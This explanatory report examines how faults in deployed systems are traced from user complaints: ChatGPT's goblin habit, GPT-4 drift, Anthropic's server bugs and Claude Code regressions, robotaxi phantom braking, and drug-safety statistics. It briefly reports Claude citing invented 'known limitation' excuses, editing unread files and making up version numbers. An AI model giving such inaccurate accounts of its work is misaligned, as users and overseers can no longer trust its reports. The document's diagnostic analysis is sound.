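Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by training small open models to mention goblins. When they trained only under a persona prompt, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. When they first trained without a system prompt and then continued under the persona, goblins appeared in 72.8% and 68.0% of answers, respectively.

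Much of that spread came directly from the first stage, which alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. The persona training raised the figure further, but without the first stage it had almost no effect outside the persona. This supports OpenAI's explanation, because goblin-filled examples in general training data could play a similar role to the first stage. The experiment doesn't exactly reproduce OpenAI's case, since Zhao and colleagues had the models imitate answers and didn't use a reward.

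OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's Thinking version. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of training data. The filter had to cover more than goblins because OpenAI had found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

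These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4. Removing the setting had therefore removed the place where goblins were most common, but not the habit other models had learned from it. OpenAI's staff noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex and added an instruction against it.

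Zhao and colleagues tested a way to stop such a habit from spreading by penalising the model during training for changing its behaviour when it had no system prompt. In one model trained to mention goblins under a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, without reducing it under the training prompt. OpenAI could in principle use a similar penalty to let one personality be odd without changing the others.

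### What outsiders could and couldn't reproduce

The public learned of the instruction in late April 2026, when OpenAI posted Codex's code on GitHub. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* lists the banned creatures, and TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) quotes a report that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. One guess at the cause was that human raters had liked goblin metaphors and training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI eventually gave a similar explanation, but blamed the reward for one personality rather than particular raters.

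A post on the forum LessWrong, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, describes an hour of tests on five GPT models. The tester asked each model ten times what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The tester took this and similar results as evidence that training from human feedback had not caused the goblin habit, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas brought it out.

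Ten clean answers can't rule out even a fairly common habit, and the tests also didn't match the reports, which was the bigger problem. Users had described goblins appearing as metaphors in ordinary conversations, but the tester asked short, isolated questions, several of them about goblins or fantasy, and never used the Nerdy prompt. Traffic data from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, gave better evidence because the models there ran without OpenAI's ban. Arena's plot confirmed that GPT models were using more creature words.

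OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April and has since become quicker to disclose odd behaviour. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI introduced that September for reporting misbehaviour publicly soon after observing it, even if the company has not explained or fixed the problem. Under such a policy, outsiders could have known about the 175% rise months earlier and looked for goblins in their own data.

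### Which reports could OpenAI test?

The reports in these two cases differed greatly in how much they gave investigators to work with:

| Report | What it gave investigators | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to Altman, March 2025 | A new kind of attachment to ChatGPT | Any sense that something was wrong |
| Testers who felt GPT-4o was "slightly off" | A warning about one version before release | A measurement |
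| The "yes-man" post | A date and the kind of fault | An example to retry |
| Flattery screenshots | Particular answers to examine | How often they occurred |
| Complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar | A version, and a reason to examine its style | A phrase to count |
| A researcher's few goblins | Exact words to search for | How common they were, and why |
| The GPT-5.4 post on Hacker News | A version, a word and quotations | A rate for other users |

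The goblin reports were the easiest to test because OpenAI could measure how often the word appeared per response across its traffic. It could then compare settings and trace the word back through training. No single word identifies flattery. "Great idea" is flattery only if the idea is bad, so someone has to judge the user's idea as well as the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI judge that does both, and it agreed with the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

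The vague complaints were still useful. Calling ChatGPT a "yes-man" described the fault well enough for OpenAI to act within days, because the change was sudden and OpenAI could restore the previous version. Complaints that GPT-5.1 was "overfamiliar" gave OpenAI a reason to examine the model's style when other measurements had shown no problem, and that search was broad enough for a colleague to add two words to it. But those users may not have been complaining about the goblins, since a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning creatures. OpenAI hasn't said whether the search explained the original complaint.

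## Why did complaints that Claude had got worse take weeks to trace?

OpenAI could search its traffic for the word "goblin", but a user who says only that a model has got worse gives engineers nothing to search for. Anthropic received many such complaints about Claude in August 2025 and March 2026, and both times it took weeks to find all the causes. The 2025 faults were in the software that serves Claude to users, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so the learned policy wasn't at fault in either case.

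### The 2023 argument about GPT-4

By mid-2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of the model and found that its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime had fallen from 84% to 51%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Chen and colleagues that a model can change its behaviour without losing an ability. Chen and colleagues had at first tested whether GPT-4 could tell primes from composites using only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, though neither could do the task. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and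 the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study, which mixed 500 primes with 500 composites. Always answering "prime" or always answering "composite" would score 50% on that mixture, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the June result but not the March one. The choice of composites may explain the March result. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30. The March version could probably recognise easy composites and guessed at the rest.

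The June version had also stopped reasoning step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might have recovered the old performance, but Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this was little comfort to users whose usual prompts had stopped working.

The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought people were more likely to be noticing flaws as the novelty wore off than seeing a real decline, but he also criticised OpenAI for not publishing release notes. Without them, users can't easily tell a real change from fading novelty. A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

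### Three server bugs in one month

The trouble began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model started going to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

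By then Anthropic had introduced two more bugs. One was the misconfiguration, dating from 25 August, that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Sonnet 4 for about a week and two other models for a few days.

The third bug was in how Claude chooses its next token. Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and picks at random among the more likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could produce different results for which candidate was most likely, so the most likely one was sometimes excluded. Anthropic had worked around a form of this problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it installed new code that it believed fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround.

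The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The results could also change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and removed the new code from that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users complained about that model. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but removed the code from it too as a precaution.

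### Why users contradicted one another

A user's chance of encountering these bugs depended on which model they used, when they used it and which company they accessed it through. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's, it affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests. The other two bugs didn't affect either service.

Misrouting was also "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 1,000 users each send 50 messages and 0.8% go to the wrong server, 400 messages are misrouted. If each message is routed independently, about 330 users get one or two bad answers each and may dismiss them. If all of a user's messages go to the same server as the first, 8 users get 50 bad answers each. Those 8 would say that Claude had become useless, and nearly everyone else would reply that it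 was fine.

The actual routing was between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but some were affected much more than others. A person using Sonnet 4 in the last days of August could also have seen the stray characters, and possibly the effects of the token-selection bug, in the same week.

### How a fault disappears into an average

Anthropic noticed complaints in early August but couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback until late in the month. A calculation with invented complaint rates shows why. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of the answers they rate, and about 5% when the fault is present. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall complaint rate is:

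0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%

Complaints have become five times as common where the fault occurs, but the total has risen by only 0.032 percentage points. To detect that rise, it has to stand out from chance. The standard error, which measures the typical random error in a rate, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a rate *p* measured over *n* rated requests. For the rise *d* to equal three standard errors, we need:

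*n* = 9 × 0.01 × 0.99 / *d*²

| Share of requests with the fault | Complaint rate | Rated requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, as on 5 August | 1.032% | About 870,000 |
| 16%, as in the worst hour | 1.64% | About 2,200 |
| 100%, looking only at the affected slice | 5% | About 56 |

The last figure is rough, because 56 requests would produce only about three complaints. The number of requests needed to detect the fault falls with the square of the share affected. The change of 29 August made the fault up to 20 times as common, so detecting it took as little as 1/400 of the requests needed before. Complaints did jump that day, but Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect them with what seemed to be a standard change to the servers.

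Only requests that users rated also count toward the 870,000. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as they did with the coding assistant Cider Chat, collecting that many ratings would take about 145 million requests. The calculation also assumes that the normal rate stays at exactly 1%. If it drifts between 0.95% and 1.05% from week to week, the company won't be able to distinguish a rise of 0.032 points from the drift, however many ratings it collects.

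Looking only at the affected requests avoids this problem, but someone has to know which requests those are. Users couldn't tell which server had answered them. Anthropic could have identified the affected requests, but it lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes.

OpenAI tackled this problem in October 2025, after similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer. OpenAI found several small problems rather than a single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

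### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 complaints also had three causes. One was the lower default reasoning effort described earlier, which lasted from 4 March to 7 April. Anthropic chose this setting even though its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices to tell them so, but most kept the default. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction applies here, because the ability was still available but most users no longer benefited from it.

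On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make resuming quicker and cheaper. But the software cleared it again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices.

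Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this. Claude Code caches recent conversation text to reuse it with less computation, but the constant deletions meant that the cached text no longer matched. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

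From 10 to 16 April, none of the three problems was active, at least for users who had installed the latest version. Users who said in mid-April that Claude Code had recovered could therefore have been right, as could those who said a few days later that it was bad again.

### Why staff and tests missed the problems

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code heavily, but many used a different build from the public one. Their build included an experiment with how the servers queued messages, which made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. When they did test public builds, the display change mentioned earlier hid the bug in most sessions. The bug had also passed code reviews by people and software, as well as several kinds of automated test. An automated test can't trigger this bug unless it leaves a session idle for an hour.

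Ordinary tests could have caught the effect of the length limit, but Anthropic's first set of evaluations showed no decline over several weeks of testing. The company found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set while removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. The 2025 evaluations had missed faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished work misses the mistakes Claude corrected along the way, which a user watching would have seen.

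Small drops are also easy to mistake for noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend giving the old and new versions the same tasks and counting only those on which exactly one version succeeds. Suppose there are 100 such tasks out of 1,000, and the old version succeeds on 65 of them and the new one on 35, a drop of three percentage points. If the versions were equally good, the old one would succeed on 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time. Comparing the total scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would make the same drop look much less convincing. With both scores near 50%, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 9% of the time.

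Kübler and colleagues could confidently detect drops as small as 0.3% in this way. Coding agents are harder to test because their results vary more between runs, so more of the disagreements are random. The method also can't detect a fault that the tasks don't trigger.

Outsiders had the same difficulty. In January 2026 *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a Hacker News post by qwesr123, reported that an independent tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. A critic on the site said the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks a day. If Claude Code solves about half of them, each day's score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Scores this noisy might be enough to show a decline over a month, but not a fault as brief as the one Anthropic's Thariq said the company introduced on 26 January and removed on the 28th.

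### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint of 2026, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, appeared on Claude Code's GitHub page in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account that filed it to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits her with the analysis.

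The data probably came from someone else. The original text is benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), whose introduction says that Claude produced the report from "my extensive data". On Hacker News, a user called noxa claimed to be the report's author and linked to a script on benvanik's GitHub account. The thousands of session files therefore seem to describe one person's work on four projects between 30 January and 1 April.

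The analysis found that Claude had started editing code without reading it properly. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. benvanik blamed a cut in Claude's reasoning, and claimed that Anthropic had concealed the cut by hiding the reasoning from users in early March.

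Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. But Cherny said the lower default effort could have shortened the reasoning, as could "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason.

The timing doesn't fully fit either side's account. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the following week, before either of Cherny's changes and within what the analysis calls the good period. The user also went from running a few sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March. A script for catching excuses such as "known limitation" caught 173 after 8 March and none before, but benvanik wrote it in response to such excuses, so it may not have existed earlier.

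Anthropic's three causes don't explain the whole decline either, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms "align closely" with them. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the first of the three changes. The data end two weeks before the length limit began, so they can't show its effect. Adaptive thinking could account for some of the February decline, but Anthropic doesn't list it as a cause.

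Some users were also right that the lower default couldn't explain the whole problem. One replied to Cherny that Claude had been rushing to finish tasks even on high effort. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was active at the time, and Anthropic fixed it a few days later. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early responses left some users feeling "gaslit". Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power, but the company said that it never intentionally degrades its models.

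### What engineers may read

Cherny asked the user who had reported the rushing to submit an example through Claude Code's bug command and post its ID. Another user posted five IDs. After reading the transcripts, Cherny reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. Claude had made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. These five conversations pointed to adaptive thinking as a possible cause, which thousands of vague complaints probably wouldn't have done.

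Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the person who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results. So the transcripts gave engineers something specific to investigate, but didn't establish the cause.

Anthropic restricts its staff's access to users' conversations, which can include confidential code and personal matters. In 2025, its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers people were complaining about elsewhere.

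Engineers can identify some faults without reading conversations. Cherny confirmed the effort setting from usage records, and engineers can use similar records to find which server handled a request. Software can also check for Thai characters in English answers, and Anthropic has added such a check to its release process. But a person or privacy-preserving software has to read a conversation to tell whether Claude has forgotten why it was making an edit.

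Relying on submitted conversations also skews the evidence towards people who notice a fault and are free to share their work. A programmer whose employer forbids sending code outside the company may have the clearest example but be unable to submit it. People who run Claude Code in automated pipelines may not see the fault until several tasks later.

Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the 2026 problems. Such examples can remain useful after a fix. *GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that collects problems from user feedback and tests later models for them, so a company can notice if an old fault returns.

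Privacy restrictions don't stop users from studying their own conversations, so benvanik could analyse thousands of sessions without Anthropic's help. But Claude Code deletes old session files by default, after 20 days according to noxa. By April, most users who wanted to compare Claude's behaviour with how it had behaved in January had to rely on memory.

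## Can statistics find a fault when nobody knows the reporting rate?

Complaints about phantom braking, goblins and Claude's declining quality all rose, and each rise could have come from a worse fault or from more people complaining. Statistical methods from drug safety can often avoid this problem by comparing groups of reports. They can show that a complaint is unusually common on one software release, even if nobody knows what share of users complain. But these methods alone can't turn complaints into a failure rate, and they work badly when every copy in a fleet has the fault to the same degree.

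### What makes up a count of reports

The number of reports that a company should expect about a fault is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × fault rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the denominator of the fault rate, such as the number of trips. Suppose a robotaxi fleet makes 2 million trips a month, a fault occurs on one trip in 10,000, and 5% of the affected riders report it. The fault occurs 200 times and the company receives 10 reports. If it receives 20 the next month, the fleet may have made twice as many trips, the fault may have become twice as common, or riders may have become twice as likely to report it. All three could also have risen by 26%, since 1.26³ ≈ 2.

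The company knows how many trips its cars made, so it can calculate the number of reports per trip. This matters for a fleet like Waymo's, which could receive five times as many complaints by the end of 2027 just because it plans to have five times as many cars. But reports per trip is still the fault rate multiplied by the reporting rate, and counting more reports won't separate the two.

The equation also leaves out mistaken reports. If one in 200,000 unaffected riders wrongly reports the same fault, the company gets another 10 reports, as many as the genuine ones. Mistaken reports matter most for rare faults, because almost every rider is unaffected and could file one.

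### Why the reporting rate moves

Drug regulators work with very low reporting rates. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, voluntary reporting misses about 95% of adverse drug reactions. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* gives a similar estimate and lists some reasons people don't report, such as lacking time, not thinking the event is serious, or not connecting it with the drug.

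A low reporting rate distorts comparisons only if it differs between problems or groups. Health professionals report severe or unexpected reactions more readily than familiar ones. Users of a fleet probably do the same, so one frightening swerve could produce more reports than a hundred awkward drop-offs.

The reporting rate also changes over time, mainly because of publicity. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a "ripple effect" across similar products, in which the withdrawal of one statin, a cholesterol drug, led to more reports about the others. News about one carmaker's phantom braking could also prompt complaints about another's.

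The monthly figures for Tesla show how abrupt such a change can be. According to The Drive's *NHTSA Reviewing Tesla Phantom Braking After Complaint Count Spikes*, the Washington Post counted no more than 5 complaints to NHTSA a month from April to September 2021, then 13 in October, 51 in November, 32 in December and 24 in January. The Post published its story on 2 February 2022, and NHTSA's totals imply that about 190 more complaints arrived in the first 16 days of that month, or about 12 a day, compared with less than one a day in January. The Post and NHTSA may have counted slightly differently, but not by enough to explain this increase. The story can't explain the jump in November, which happened before it was published and was part of what it reported.

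Duplicates also inflate counts, because one event enters the file several times. In the phantom-braking case, NHTSA told Tesla to count a crash three times if it appeared in both an owner's complaint and a field report. This makes sense for an agency that wants every document, but the total is then a poor count of events. Cutroneo and colleagues write that duplication in the US drug database is sometimes "extreme" and can inflate a signal or hide one. No method reliably finds every duplicate, so they recommend that someone also read the reports.

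Copied reports are harder to handle because they come from different people. A user who has read a popular post may repeat its wording, or blame the fault it describes for an unrelated problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that social media also favours problems that make good posts. ChatGPT's flattery affected most users and was easy to joke about, whereas posts about a serious fault that affects a small group may never spread. It helps to check whether a report contains a correct detail that wasn't public when the person wrote it, since they couldn't have copied that detail from the news.

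### Comparing shares instead of counts

Drug regulators seldom know how many people took a drug and had a given reaction. They use *disproportionality*, which compares how large a share of reports one problem takes in one group and in others. The same method works for software releases. In this invented example, the problem is sudden braking:

| | Sudden braking | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
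| New release | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other releases | *c* = 50 | *d* = 9,950 | 10,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = *ad*/*bc* = (30 × 9,950) / (970 × 50) ≈ 6.2

Sudden braking therefore makes up six times as large a share of complaints on the new release. The main advantage of these ratios is that some changes in reporting cancel out. If riders on the new release become twice as likely to report everything, the company gets 60 braking reports out of 2,000, and the PRR is still 6. If a news story triples the number of braking complaints on every release, the counts become 90 and 150, but the ROR stays at 6.2 and the PRR falls only to 5.7.

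But suppose the story blames the new release, and only people using that release complain more about braking. The counts are then 90 and 50, and the ROR triples to 18.5 even though the cars brake exactly as before. Disproportionality therefore corrects for publicity about a product or a problem, but not for publicity that links the two.

The ratios also depend on what else people complain about. If the new release has an unpopular screen layout that draws 4,000 extra complaints, sudden braking's share falls to 30 reports in 5,000 and its PRR drops from 6 to 1.2. Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking, and suggest repeating the analysis without the reports that cause it. Conversely, a release that halves all other complaints will roughly double the PRR of a problem it hasn't affected.

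A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that the problem is six times as common, because the PRR doesn't use the number of trips. If the new release made 1 million trips and the others made 10 million, there were 30 braking reports per million trips on the new release and 5 on the others, a ratio of 6. If the new release made only 500,000 trips, it had 60 reports per million and the ratio is 12, but the PRR is still 6. Cutroneo and colleagues report that studies comparing ratios like the PRR with measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations, and only for some kinds of reaction.

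### When is a ratio high enough to investigate?

One common rule requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and chance alone gives a value above roughly 4 about 5% of the time. Another rule requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1, and at least three or five reports. The sudden-braking example passes both easily, with a chi-square of about 75 and an interval for the ROR of 3.9 to 9.7.

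The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. A low threshold produces more alarms than staff can investigate, and a high one delays the discovery of real problems. A company that tracks 200 kinds of complaint in 50 slices makes 10,000 comparisons. Even if no slice differed from the rest, up to about 250 of those comparisons could put the lower end of the interval above 1 by chance.

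Passing a threshold is only a reason to read the reports. Staff must then check whether the reports describe similar events in similar conditions, whether they are duplicates, and whether something else could explain them. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published drug studies skip this step and treat a high ratio as proof that a drug is dangerous.

Very small counts cause the most false alarms. Suppose a company expected 0.05 reports of some rare problem on a release and received one. The observed number is 20 times the expected number, but a single confused rider could have caused that. Statisticians deal with this by *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate towards "no difference" when there is little evidence behind it. *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* describes a simple version that adds 0.5 to both numbers:

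(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5) = 1.5 / 0.55 ≈ 2.7

The single report now gives a ratio of 2.7 instead of 20. The same correction hardly changes the sudden-braking result. If braking reports were spread in proportion to all reports, the new release would have 80 × 1,000/11,000, or about 7.3 of them. It had 30, so the ratio moves only from 4.1 to 3.9. (These figures are lower than the PRR because the expected number includes the new release's own reports.)

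The 0.5 comes from a Bayesian calculation, which combines a starting belief with data. Let λ be the true ratio of observed to expected reports. Before seeing any reports, the analyst gives λ a gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, which has an average of 1 but allows for much lower and much higher values. If the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the formula above gives the average of λ after the data arrive. The calculation also gives a range for λ. For the single report, the lower end is about 0.2, which is below 1 and so is no evidence of a problem. For the 30 braking reports, it is about 2.7.

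Shrinkage is useful for ranking thousands of complaints, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a report that is alarming on its own. Drug regulators keep separate lists of "designated medical events", rare and serious reactions that are often caused by a drug, so that staff don't have to wait for more reports. A robotaxi company could reasonably keep a similar list that includes a car driving towards a child.

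### When every copy has the fault

A PRR can reveal a fault only if there is a comparison group that has less of it. Drug regulators can usually find one, because most of the people in their databases took some other drug. A fleet may have no such group. If all of a company's cars brake suddenly for no reason, braking might account for 3% of complaints in Phoenix, in Austin and for each model of car. Every PRR would then be 1, even though riders everywhere would notice the problem.

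Investigators then have to look for a comparison elsewhere. Comparing a release with earlier ones is difficult because season, publicity and the mix of roads also change between releases. A staged rollout gives a fairer comparison because cars with the old and new software are on the road in the same weeks, and a news story reaches the riders of both. The company should choose which cars to update first at random, because if it starts with all of Phoenix, it can't tell whether a rise in reports came from the release or from something else in Phoenix that month. Robotaxi riders can't see which software their car is running, so they can't blame the new version out of habit, as users of a chatbot with a visible version name might.

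Comparing settings can be very informative when only one of them triggers the fault. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins partly because responses under one personality setting mentioned them at about 78 times the rate of the rest. But by GPT-5.5 the habit had spread beyond that setting, and the setting no longer existed, so the same comparison would have been impossible.

In a 2024 letter to Tesla during its phantom-braking investigation, NHTSA asked for data on "peer vehicles", which it defined as Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Comparing them with the 2021 and 2022 cars under investigation could show whether something about the older cars was to blame. But the newer cars also ran Tesla's driver-assistance software, so a similar rate in both groups could mean either that the older cars were normal or that both groups had the same fault. NHTSA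 also asked for the software version in each car at the time of each incident, which would allow it to compare releases across both groups.

Cars from other manufacturers don't share the software, but they may have faults of their own, and their owners may drive on different roads and complain more or less readily. In 2007, NHTSA's air-bag investigator was reassured because the Cobalt's rate of air-bag complaints was similar to that of comparable cars, although the Cobalt's faulty ignition switch was disabling its air bags.

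Running the comparison separately within each place or group of users can help. The European Medicines Agency reports that this found more true drug reactions with fewer false alarms in large international databases. Small databases may not benefit, because each subgroup has too few reports. For example, a new robotaxi service with 40 complaints can't usefully divide them by city, release and weather.

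### Testing after every report

Companies and regulators check reports as they come in, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. If a team tests each week's reports separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets investigators check after every report while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit.

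The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of the population. For a robotaxi fleet, the population could be all trips and the group could be night trips on one release. The investigator chooses a factor, β, and tests whether the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of trips. If the group makes up 10% of trips and β is 1.5, the investigator tests whether it accounts for more than 15% of reports. Unlike the PRR, this test requires the number of trips in each group, which a fleet operator normally has.

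A large share of reports could still come from people who complain more. Dai and colleagues deal with this by making an explicit assumption about reporting. Let ρ be the number of reports per actual fault across the whole population, and ρ_G the same number within the group. Then:

(share of reports) / (share of population) = relative risk × (ρ_G/ρ)

Relative risk is the group's fault rate divided by the average fault rate. If the left side is at least β and ρ_G is at most *b* times ρ, the relative risk is at least β/*b*. In the researchers' example, no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per fault, and the test finds a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75. That group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so it experiences the fault at least 40% more often than average.

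Investigators can't estimate *b* from the data. If a viral video doubled the group's reporting, *b* would be 2 and the same result would guarantee only that the relative risk is at least 0.875, which is no evidence of a problem. The formula is still useful because it shows how much extra reporting would explain a result away. A group over-represented by a factor of 10 would need to report ten times as readily as average, and investigators can judge whether that is plausible.

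Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the group's actual fault rate, but it requires more knowledge of reporting. Let *t* be the rate at which affected people in the group report, and *m* the rate at which unaffected people report by mistake, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for everyone. The minimum is:

fault rate ≥ (β − *m*) / (*t* − *m*)

In the robotaxi example at the start of this section, 2 million trips produced 20 reports, or one per 100,000 trips, and half of the reports were mistaken. Affected riders report 5% of the time, so *t* is 5,000. Unaffected riders report once in 200,000 trips, so *m* is 0.5. If a group with the same reporting habits is over-represented by a factor of 1.5, its fault rate is at least 1/4,999.5, or about one in 5,000 trips. That is twice the fleet's average fault rate, not 1.5 times, because the mistaken reports dilute the difference.

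### How a bet limits false alarms

The version of the test that Dai and colleagues prefer works like a series of bets that the group is over-represented. Imagine starting with $1. Each new report multiplies the money by one of two numbers:

if the report comes from the group: 1 + λ(1 − βμ⁰)

if it comes from anyone else: 1 − λβμ⁰

Here μ⁰ is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the method sets before using the report. For a group with 10% of trips and β = 1.5, the largest bet multiplies the money by 1.85 when the report comes from the group and by 0.85 when it doesn't. If the group supplies 15% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If the group supplies less than 15%, the money shrinks on average.

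By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets of this kind has at most a 1% chance of *ever* reaching $100. This limit holds however long the betting lasts, so investigators can check the balance after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm. To test several groups at once, Dai and colleagues raise the target. With 29 groups and an overall false-alarm limit of 10%, each group has to reach 29/0.1 = $290.

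Suppose the group in the example actually supplies 40% of reports. With the largest bet, the money typically grows by about 16% per report and reaches $290 after about 38 reports. Testing ten times as many groups would raise the target to $2,900, which would take only about 15 more reports to reach.

The guarantee assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the group's share of the population is known. Both assumptions can easily fail in a fleet. Ten copies of one complaint from this group would multiply the money by 1.85¹⁰, or about 470, and could set off the alarm by themselves. During a rollout, a release's share of trips also changes daily, so an analyst who uses last week's share may flag the new release only because more cars now have it. Dai and colleagues explain that other statistical models can relax the independence assumption, but a company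 would still need to remove duplicates and update the shares.

### What the test found in real data

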